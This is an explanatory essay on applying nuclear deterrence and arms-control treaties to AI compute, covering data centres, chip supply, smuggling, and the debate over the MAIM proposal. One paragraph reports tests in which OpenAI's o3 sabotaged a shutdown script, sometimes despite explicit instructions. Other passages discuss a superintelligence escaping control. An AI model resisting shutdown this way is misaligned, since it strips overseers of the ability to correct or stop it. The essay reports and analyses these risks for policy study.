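# Nuclear-Style Deterrence and Arms-Control Treaties for AI Compute

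## What would it mean to treat AI compute like nuclear weapons?

The most capable AI systems come from data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a city. These sites supply compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, mostly from specialised chips. Such sites are hard to hide, and few companies can afford one. Some strategists therefore compare compute with nuclear weapons, or with the uranium and plutonium inside them, and ask whether the methods governments have used to manage nuclear weapons since 1945 could also work for compute.

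Some people expect rival powers to hold each other back by threatening to sabotage each other's data centres, much as nuclear powers do with missiles. Others want governments to sign a treaty that limits compute, with inspectors to verify compliance. Others think AI is too unlike nuclear weapons for either plan to work.

### Compute and the places that supply it

Training a model means running huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, along the way. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, it uses. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. Elon Musk's company xAI released a model called Grok 4 in 2025. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps statistics on the AI industry,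 estimates that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 trillion trillion operations. A 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do the same work. Epoch AI also estimated that the compute used to train the leading models was growing about fivefold a year.

Developers divide this much arithmetic among tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A training cluster is a large group of AI chips networked together to train one model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes a common way to split the work, called data parallelism. Several copies of the model train at once, each on its own portion of the data. Each copy updates its parameters and then synchronises them with the other copies. Synchronising requires very fast connections between chips, which for most of the technology's history meant using specialised equipment inside a single cluster.

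Packing chips closely also makes the sites easy to spot. One of Nvidia's standard racks, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 AI chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators cool the chips with liquid and expel the heat through large outdoor cooling units, which are visible in satellite photographs.

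Training a model at a single site is becoming less necessary. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. They expect more training to be split this way because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* judged it technically feasible to spread one very large run over dozens of sites thousands of kilometres apart. But Epoch AI's best guess in late 2025 was that single-site training would remain the norm for another two years.

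Very few companies design and make AI chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei are the largest designers, and by late 2025 Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Most designers send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC combines each processor with high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that etch the finest features onto silicon.

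China is partly cut off from this chain. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times, and its controls also limited Huawei's access to TSMC. Huawei now produces its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain, and they accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. China also gets chips through smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about a third of China's total, though the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

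Analysts often rank large data centers by IT power, the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone, without the cooling. In September 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis led Epoch AI's ranking with an estimated 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts it second in November, behind New Carlisle, an Amazon site that Anthropic uses, which has 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 still leads in computing capacity. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *AI data centers updates*, and include a large Chinese site for comparison.

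| Site | Companies | IT power (megawatts) | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | $39.3 billion |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Anthropic, Cursor | 946 | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | $6.4 billion |

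Epoch AI estimates all of these figures from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It believes about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site's full capacity does not necessarily go to one training run, since operators can divide it among many jobs and customers. The ranking also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

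### How nuclear deterrence works

Deterring a government means discouraging it from acting by changing what it expects to happen if it does. A government thinking of attacking a neighbour, for example, weighs what it could gain, and how likely it is to succeed, against the harm it could suffer in return, and how likely that harm is.

Deterrence by punishment raises the expected harm from an act by threatening retaliation. During the Cold War, for example, the United States warned that it would answer a Soviet nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Deterrence by denial reduces the expected gain by making the act unlikely to succeed. NATO kept large armies in West Germany partly so that Soviet commanders could not count on overrunning the country in a few days.

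With nuclear weapons, it matters a great deal who fires first. A first strike aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. A second strike is retaliation with whatever has survived. In the early 1960s, American Jupiter missiles stood in the open in Turkey, where a Soviet attack could easily have destroyed them. They were of little use except for firing first, so both sides had a reason to strike quickly in a crisis. Missile submarines have the opposite effect. Because the enemy cannot find and destroy them, their owner can wait to see whether an alarm is false.

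Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. The US Defense Department's rough standard in the late 1960s was that the US forces that survived a Soviet attack should be able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. When both sides have such forces, neither gains anything by striking first. MAD is a form of deterrence by punishment, and it can exist even if neither government planned it.

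A preventive attack, by contrast, is meant to stop a rival that is not about to strike from becoming stronger. (If the rival is about to strike, the attack is usually called pre-emptive.) The attacker fears that a strike that would work now may be hopeless in ten years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two examples from the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, but Israel carried out preventive attacks on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.

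### What the nuclear treaties did

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was meant to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small. Members that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share the technology and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, the treaty offered cooperation on civilian nuclear power, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check that it stayed civilian.

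In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, explained that the inspections had a large gap. Under a basic agreement, governments declare which materials and facilities the inspectors may see. Iraq was able to run a covert weapons programme, which came to light only around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with stricter rules, the Additional Protocol, but they apply only to states that volunteer for them, about 140 by Robichaud's count. Still, only nine states have the bomb today, whereas President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Besides the treaty, Robichaud credits both superpowers' offers of protection to allies that went without nuclear weapons, exporters' tighter controls after India's test in 1974, and a norm against acquiring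 the bomb.

None of this did much to shrink the arsenals that already existed. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with those in separate agreements. The first important one, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, allowed each side only two sites for shooting down incoming long-range missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced that to one site. The treaty limited defences because a country that could strike first and then shoot down the few missiles coming back would have little to fear from retaliation, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Each side used its own satellites to check that the other was complying. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

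The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) cut the weapons themselves. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules, on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads. Under both treaties, the two sides exchanged data on their forces and inspected each other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

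### Deterrence, a treaty, or neither

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, set out the deterrence position. They worry about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might gain a lead large enough to dominate all others, including nuclear-armed ones, and a state that built it and lost control of it would endanger everybody. They reason that rivals would not tolerate either risk, and could disrupt the project by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and they think the leading AI powers are already in it.

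People who favour a treaty tend to start with international inspections. In May 2023 the founders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also proposed a body modelled on the IAEA. Later draft treaties add a compute cap, a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model or held in one place. They also need verification, a way for parties to check that the others comply. Chips would have the role that highly enriched uranium and plutonium have in nuclear controls. Robichaud drew that comparison in Asterisk, arguing that compute is probably the limiting factor for AI and that outsiders can locate and observe the clusters that provide it.

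Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that advanced chips are a finite physical input and that few actors have enough of them. But they find the differences between the two technologies more significant than the similarities, and they do not think the approach used for nuclear weapons will prevent the most dangerous uses of AI. They want governments to concentrate on rules for behaviour. One of their precedents is the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, though both countries kept the ability to do so. Another is the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restrained how the two countries' forces behaved when operating close together without limiting the forces themselves. A similar agreement for AI might require states to give notice of dangerous incidents or large training runs.

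States can combine deterrence with treaties, as the nuclear powers did. The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences, which helped to keep the threat of retaliation credible. According to Robichaud, the NPT and the controls around it worked partly because sanctions and military force backed them. His examples of force are the two Israeli raids, though Israel never joined the treaty. Some of Hendrycks and colleagues' recommendations would also fit into an arms-control agreement. They want more transparency into data centres, sites far from population centres, and clearly communicated escalation ladders, so that rivals know in advance what response to expect at each step. Parties to a compute treaty could likewise keep sabotage in reserve against a state that broke it.

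## Is AI compute comparable to nuclear weapons or to uranium?

Some people compare advanced AI with nuclear weapons, because both could kill a great many people. Others compare AI chips with enriched uranium, because both are scarce and a country needs large amounts of one to build advanced AI and of the other to build a bomb. Either comparison could hold without the other, because how much harm AI could do doesn't determine how easily governments could track and control the chips.

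A public dispute over chip exports in 2026 conflated the two comparisons. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that President Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) gives the rest of the sentence, in which the seller brags that Boeing made the casings. It also reports that Nvidia and Microsoft planned to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. Amodei made the same comparison in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to dev.ua, he argued that China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing chips, and that Americans have no reason to give its AI industry a "giant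 boost" at a critical time.

In April the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Amodei's comparison, and Huang called it "lunacy". Patel, who said he was playing devil's advocate, then compared AI compute to enriched uranium instead. Enriched uranium has good uses as well as bad ones, he said, and Americans still don't want to send it to other countries. Huang called that a "lousy analogy" and said, "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they can make themselves." Patel accepted that compute is not a nuclear weapon but maintained that it "enables a weapon of a kind". According to Tom's Hardware, Huang later told a Stanford class that the nuclear comparison made no sense.

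Amodei's version of the comparison fails if taken literally, because H200 chips can't blow up a city. Patel's version is more careful, and most of the serious disagreement is about it.

### Comparing AI with the bomb

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People usually worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid.

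In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of security flaws unknown to the software's makers, across every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) conclude that one private company can now produce offensive cyber capability on a scale that states cannot match. Even so, the comparison with nuclear weapons is loose, because defenders can repair software before an attack, while they have no similar way to protect a city from a warhead. Anthropic held the model back and gave selected organisations early access so that they could make these repairs.

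Both technologies are also dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military applications. Nuclear fission can generate electricity or destroy a city, as it did at Hiroshima. An AI model that is good at finding software flaws is equally useful to people who fix them and people who exploit them.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay for the national security magazine War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) examines three parts of the comparison that she thinks others have neglected: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project. She finds the comparison useful up to a point for command and control. The American president can order a nuclear launch alone, from anywhere. The head of a leading AI company can likewise decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Many people dislike leaving either decision to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits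 on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. But a launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while harm from a released model comes later, when other people misuse it.

People who look after nuclear weapons try to prevent accidents, theft and unauthorised launches. AI developers have to prevent theft and misuse too, but they also have to worry about what the model itself will do, a problem that warheads don't present. Dodge and Hochberg cite tests from May 2025 in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, checked whether models would let themselves be shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7. The tests were contrived, and o3 is now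 an old model.

The Manhattan Project comparison has already affected policy. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and that the US government needs time to deal with the threats. A project modelled on the original would be a race, which would leave little time to deal with them.

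### Comparing chips with enriched uranium

Uranium is fairly common, but less than 1% of the natural metal is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, and bombs need around 90%. Enriching uranium to that level takes large numbers of centrifuges, which few countries have. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, so its inspectors know how much missing material should alarm them.

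Chips fit this pattern fairly well. AI chips are scarce even though silicon is common, because making them requires TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. The same chips can train a translation model or a dangerous one, much as the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs.

A large training run also needs far more chips than anyone could run in a garage. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and training runs often achieve about 40% of that. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take roughly 160,000 H100s three months.

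AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the uranium comparison. It describes the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel for nuclear materials. A cartel works only while its members control something that others can't get elsewhere, and the article finds no ingredient of AI that meets this condition. Compute comes closest, but smugglers already move restricted Nvidia chips into China. Chinese companies may also learn to make equivalents in time, and export controls give them more reason to try. Better algorithms could also reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

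Much of this was true of uranium as well. Pakistan enriched its own, using centrifuge designs that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and North Korea also built enrichment plants. So Huang's objection that the Chinese can make chips themselves does not distinguish chips from uranium. Nuclear export controls made the bomb slower and more expensive to build, though not impossible, and fewer governments went through with it. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the Western hold on chipmaking has a half-life of five to ten years, which is short in nuclear terms but long in AI.

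The amount of smuggling is a stronger objection. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If those chips were gathered in one place, they would be enough for four training runs of Grok 4's size at once. If smugglers had moved enough enriched uranium for four bombs, it would have been one of the worst failures in the history of nuclear controls. One response to the chip smuggling came in February 2025, when prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading Dell and Supermicro about where their servers were going.

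Patel's argument does not require a perfect blockade. He said AI developers in both the United States and China, including people at DeepSeek and Qwen, call compute their main bottleneck, and he cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. Even if China could eventually train a model like Mythos, a lead in compute let an American company train one first and gave defenders a head start.

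Huang replied that China already had enough compute. He said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing capacity, that China makes 60% or more of the world's mainstream chips, and that its cheap energy lets it connect larger numbers of older chips. He is probably right about training. If Epoch AI's estimates are correct, China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, far more than a run like Grok 4's requires. But that is less than twice what the Colossus 2 site in Tennessee has now, and China has to divide it among all its developers and their customers. Huang also said in the same conversation that the United States had a hundred times more compute than anywhere else, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates and with his claim that China has enough.

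Neither man dwelt on the fact that an AI developer can rent chips in another country over the internet, while a bomb-maker needs the uranium in hand. Dodge and Hochberg describe a Reuters review of more than 50 public tender documents, which found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted US chips through cloud services. Controls on shipping the hardware do not stop this. However, a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a uranium supplier cannot disable what it has already delivered.

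### AI is a general-purpose technology

AI Frontiers points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. The most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission is in weapons. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, because almost every industry uses it and armies use it for many purposes besides weapons, such as logistics and maintenance.

OpenAI's founders proposed something like an IAEA for AI in 2023, but a February 2026 paper from the company used general-purpose technologies as its precedents. In *AI and International Security*, Laird (2026) says its researchers interviewed former defence secretaries and national security advisers. They concluded that AI would affect security mainly by changing the foundations of national power, and less through autonomous weapons or cyber operations. Huang made the point more bluntly when he told Patel that Patel's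 logic would apply just as well to microprocessors, memory chips or electricity.

But governments can restrict a dangerous part of a technology without restricting the rest. They let farmers buy fertiliser, but many track who buys large amounts of ammonium nitrate because it is also an explosive. A compute cap could apply only to the few companies whose training runs exceed a certain number of FLOP, not to hospitals and banks. Patel also reminded Huang that the United States already restricts exports of equipment for making advanced memory chips, even though memory goes into nearly everything.

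Because AI compute has so many uses, countries would give up more under a treaty limiting it than they did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons under that treaty could keep their power stations and lost very little economically. A country that accepted a compute cap might lose a model that would have helped to cure diseases as well as one that would have helped to cause them, and a single model might have done both.

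### Private companies build it and sell it

The US government ran the Manhattan Project and owned the results. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) notes that AI's main developers, investment and intellectual property are all private. He cautiously cites an estimate that the business opportunity is worth $14 quadrillion. The figure warrants caution because it is more than a hundred times annual world economic output. But even a small fraction of it would be enough to make companies race, and Poneman thinks governments have already missed the chance to monopolise the technology.

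The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reserved ownership of fissile material for the government, and private companies could not own any until 1964. By then the controls were in place, and the companies had to accept them. With AI, governments would have to impose controls on companies that already own the chips and have customers all over the world.

That is harder politically, but inspectors do visit private businesses. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, they check commercial chemical plants whose products could go into weapons. Governments also have a good deal of power over AI companies already. Nvidia needed Washington's permission to sell the H200 in China. (A government with a 25% share of the revenue also has a reason to keep the sales going.)

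Private ownership mostly means that domestic law has to come before a treaty. A treaty binds states, so each state needs laws that bind its companies before it can keep an international promise. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast discussion between two nuclear policy specialists, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building an international framework, and should come first.

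### People can copy a trained model

Every nuclear bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, but a trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who has it can make as many copies as they like.

Klyman and Piliero point out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that intelligence agencies can notice when reactors, fuel, centrifuges or scientists move across borders, partly because so few countries have nuclear programmes to watch. But once a developer releases an AI model openly, hardly anything can stop it from spreading. People can also cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous data (fine-tuning). According to AI Frontiers, companies often want their models to spread because that is how they make money.

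Developers can copy some of a model's capabilities without obtaining its weights. Dodge and Hochberg say that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, almost certainly used the outputs of Western models to train R1, which it released openly in January 2025. DeepSeek reportedly spent under $6 million on the training, and when investors took notice, Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in a single day. Nuclear material can't be copied this way, because examining someone else's uranium or plutonium does not help you make your own.

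Patel replies that copies are useless without chips to run them. He said a country with a million AI hackers is much more dangerous than one with a thousand, and that the only difference between the two is compute. This argument works well for harms that depend on volume, such as cyberattacks on thousands of companies at once, but badly for harms that need only one good answer. Somebody who wants a model's help to design a pathogen needs a few chips for a few weeks, and no plausible system of controls would detect that.

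Controls on compute are most effective before a model is trained and while few people have it. A treaty could stop a developer from training the model, and sabotage could delay the training. But destroying the data centre a month after the model file has leaked would achieve almost nothing.

### Its value grows by degrees

A country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and an AI Frontiers essay argues that even an old, crude one has huge implications for international politics. The essay cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a sign of how much governments care about that threshold. AI has had no such threshold so far. A better model is more useful than a worse one, just as a modern aircraft carrier is more useful than an old one. Patel agreed even while defending the uranium comparison, telling Huang that there was no "key threshold of compute"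 and that any additional amount was helpful.

AI Frontiers concedes that a breakthrough to superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, although it calls the concept of superintelligence ambiguous and unproven. A Modern War Institute at West Point essay on whether superintelligence would be a turning point comparable to the first atomic test in 1945 notes that officials and experts often look for lessons in the period when only the United States had the bomb. The United States failed to dominate the Soviet Union during that monopoly, which lasted four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. The precedent is therefore weak evidence that being first with AI would be decisive. But an AI that could keep improving itself, and perhaps disable a rival's weapons, would be very different from a small stock of bombs.

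The two views support different policies. If the value of compute grows by degrees, a threat to attack a data centre over a slightly larger training run is hard to believe, because the attacker would be risking a war to prevent a small disadvantage. A treaty is easier, because a country that cheats a little gains only a little, so inspectors don't have to catch every violation.

If one breakthrough would bring permanent dominance, the threat becomes more believable, since the rivals have nearly everything to lose. But inspectors would have to catch every serious violation, and the leading country would have little reason to sign. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement much weaker than a cap, under which the United States and China would only declare their large training runs in advance. He thinks they might want this if neither expected a small, temporary lead to turn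 into a lasting monopoly. A country that expected such a monopoly and thought it was winning would not want to give any warning. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equal and vulnerable. Daley doubts that a race with a permanent winner would offer a comparable basis for restraint.

### The harm comes through many users

Only a few governments can fire a nuclear weapon, but millions of people use AI models, and a harmful model would do its damage through some of those users. According to a Foreign Affairs essay on problems with the nuclear-AI analogy, which Gibbons quotes, there is "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability in the nuclear world.

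*Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), argues that nuclear winter is a better comparison for AI than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting, through a chain of effects that nobody can predict exactly. The article describes AI's harms as similar disruptions to large systems, such as disinformation eroding trust and social media algorithms increasing polarisation. If that is the main danger, a rival government would have no single act to deter.

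AI Frontiers goes further and questions whether models add much to the danger of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It argues that more physics PhDs would also make such weapons easier for a country to build, and nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. But a PhD takes years and produces one physicist, who may well object to weapons work on moral grounds. Once a model can do the same work, anyone with enough chips can run thousands of copies.

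It also matters that many users depend on few developers. Anthropic could decide who got Mythos Preview first because nobody else had it. As long as a model stays on its developer's computers, governments can deal with one company. They need to reach individual users only if the model is openly released or stolen. Rules about release are still separate from limits on training, since a compute cap would affect which models exist but not who uses the permitted ones.

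### Can anyone count and cap an industry?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that it is a "category error" to count and cap AI as START did warheads. In their view AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over the industrial inputs to it, meaning compute, chip factories, talent and energy. They give the example of a model that writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a phishing campaign at noon and helps to design proteins in the evening. An inspector who counted the chips would find the same number each time. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the part of the paper that makes this argument, working from a conversation with one of them.)

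The objection is a good one against a treaty modelled on START, but it is weaker against one modelled on the IAEA's inspections of civilian industry, where the same material could be used in a power station or a bomb. Those inspections don't necessarily cap how much material a country holds. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for thousands of bombs. It can do so because inspectors keep checking that none has gone missing. The IAEA's job is easier in one respect, though, because someone who diverts plutonium to a weapon has to move it, whereas chips can be put to a prohibited use without being moved.

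Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal also depends on tracking chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent for as long as possible. If officials know enough about who has the chips to enforce that, they have some of the information a treaty would need. Dodge and Hochberg could fairly answer that a treaty requires China's cooperation and export controls do not. They are convinced that China would cheat, and they may be right, but that objection applies to any arms treaty with China, including one on tanks.

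Daley draws on nuclear history more narrowly, calling the analogy "methodological, not strategic". He does not expect AI rivals to behave like nuclear ones, but he thinks arms-control scholars have developed useful ways to think about what inspectors can observe and which secrets they might learn. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the governments, not seismologists, chose these numbers, based on how much uncertainty they would accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Whatever the differences between AI and a bomb, a government negotiating over data centres would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

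Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania, describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental work. It suggests an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military applications from civilian ones. If AI Frontiers is right that nuclear non-proliferation was itself an export cartel, this proposal is closer to the nuclear model than it sounds. An AI cartel would also face the same smuggling problem.

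### Which differences matter?

In the table, a difference weakens deterrence if it makes the threat of sabotage less believable or sabotage less effective. It weakens a treaty if it makes limits on compute harder to agree on or check.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | AI | What the difference weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian value | Supplies under 10% of the world's energy | Useful in almost every industry | Treaties, because a cap costs members more |
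| Ownership | Governments own the weapons | Companies own most of the chips and models | Neither, if governments can regulate the companies |
| Smuggling | A few dozen kilograms would be a crisis | Hundreds of thousands of chips have reached China | Treaties, because a cheat could use hidden chips |
| Remote use | A bomb-maker needs the material in hand | Developers can rent chips abroad | Both, because the site may be in a third country |
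| Copying | Each bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone with the file can copy a model | Both, once a model has spread |
| Strategic value so far | The first bomb is a threshold | Better models bring gradual gains | Deterrence, because few would risk war over a small gain |
| Prospect of lasting dominance | The US monopoly lasted four years | Superintelligence might give a permanent lead | Treaties, because a confident leader has little reason to sign |
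| Source of the harm | A few governments | Many users, after release | Both, because neither reaches individual users |
| Evidence of purpose | Diverting material means moving it | The same chips can switch tasks without moving | Both, because inspectors and attackers could misjudge a site |

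## How would deterrence by threatened sabotage work?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025, when the American lead in AI looked smaller than it had a few months earlier. DeepSeek had released R1 in January, and Hendrycks and Schmidt called this "a dangerous inflection point" in a Time article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. Some American strategists wanted a new Manhattan Project, in which the United States would extend its lead, build superintelligence first and then tell other countries what to do. Hendrycks said on a Lawfare podcast that this plan no longer looked robust, because nobody could assume a large lead (*Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025).

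Hendrycks and colleagues compared that plan with three others. The first was to leave developers alone. The second was a moratorium, which they considered unstable because either side could abandon it at any time. They preferred the third, in which several powers have advanced AI and none can use it to dominate the rest. MAIM is the part of their strategy that is supposed to stop any power from trying to dominate. The other parts are keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

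### The argument for MAIM

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state that builds superintelligence will either control it or lose control of it, and its rivals are in danger either way.
2. The rivals will see this coming and act to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. Large AI projects are easy to disrupt and hard to protect.
4. A state that wants to dominate the others through AI should therefore expect to fail, and will hold back.

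Deterrence depends on what governments believe as well as on what is true. A leader who wrongly thinks the country's data centres are safe from attack has no reason to hold back, and rivals may then have to carry out their threat.

### Why rivals would feel threatened

A state that controlled a superintelligence could use it to develop weapons that take away a rival's second strike, which nuclear deterrence depends on. Hendrycks's examples include a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike, and technology that exposes submarines by making the oceans transparent. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry less about any one weapon than about how quickly such a state could invent and build new ones. They also point out that American assurances of peaceful use would do little to reassure Russia.

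*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If Fearon is right, a controlled superintelligence is less dangerous than Hendrycks thinks. But a government would have to decide whether to act before anyone had tested Fearon's claim. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

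A superintelligence that escaped control would threaten everyone, including the allies of the state that built it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and machine learning pioneer, who said there is "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. The argument doesn't require every government to accept this risk. A commenter on Hendrycks's LessWrong post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025) wrote that a government need only believe superintelligence is possible. A government that doubts anyone would lose control of a superintelligence still has to fear a rival that controls one.

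It is harder to predict what frightened governments would do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that adversaries of the United States may be tempted into preventive conflict, and could accept a risk of nuclear war to protect their sovereignty. Hendrycks and Khoja start from routine government work. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology, and military cyber units prepare ways to disrupt it. So a government could have the means to sabotage an AI project well before its leaders had thought much about superintelligence.

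### The proposed trigger is AI research without humans

Rivals need to watch for a warning sign that appears before a superintelligence exists, because by then it may be too late to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose watching for intelligence recursion, meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems, with each generation designing the next. They distinguish this from AI-assisted research, in which people still direct the work.

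Hendrycks gave a rough illustration on the podcast. He said OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers, and that if it had an AI that could do their job, it could run 100,000 copies, each at 100 times human speed. In a single day, those copies would do as much work as the 200 people could do in about 137 years. Progress would speed up by less than that, because the copies would have to share the chips needed for experiments. But even a far smaller speedup could turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals couldn't close.

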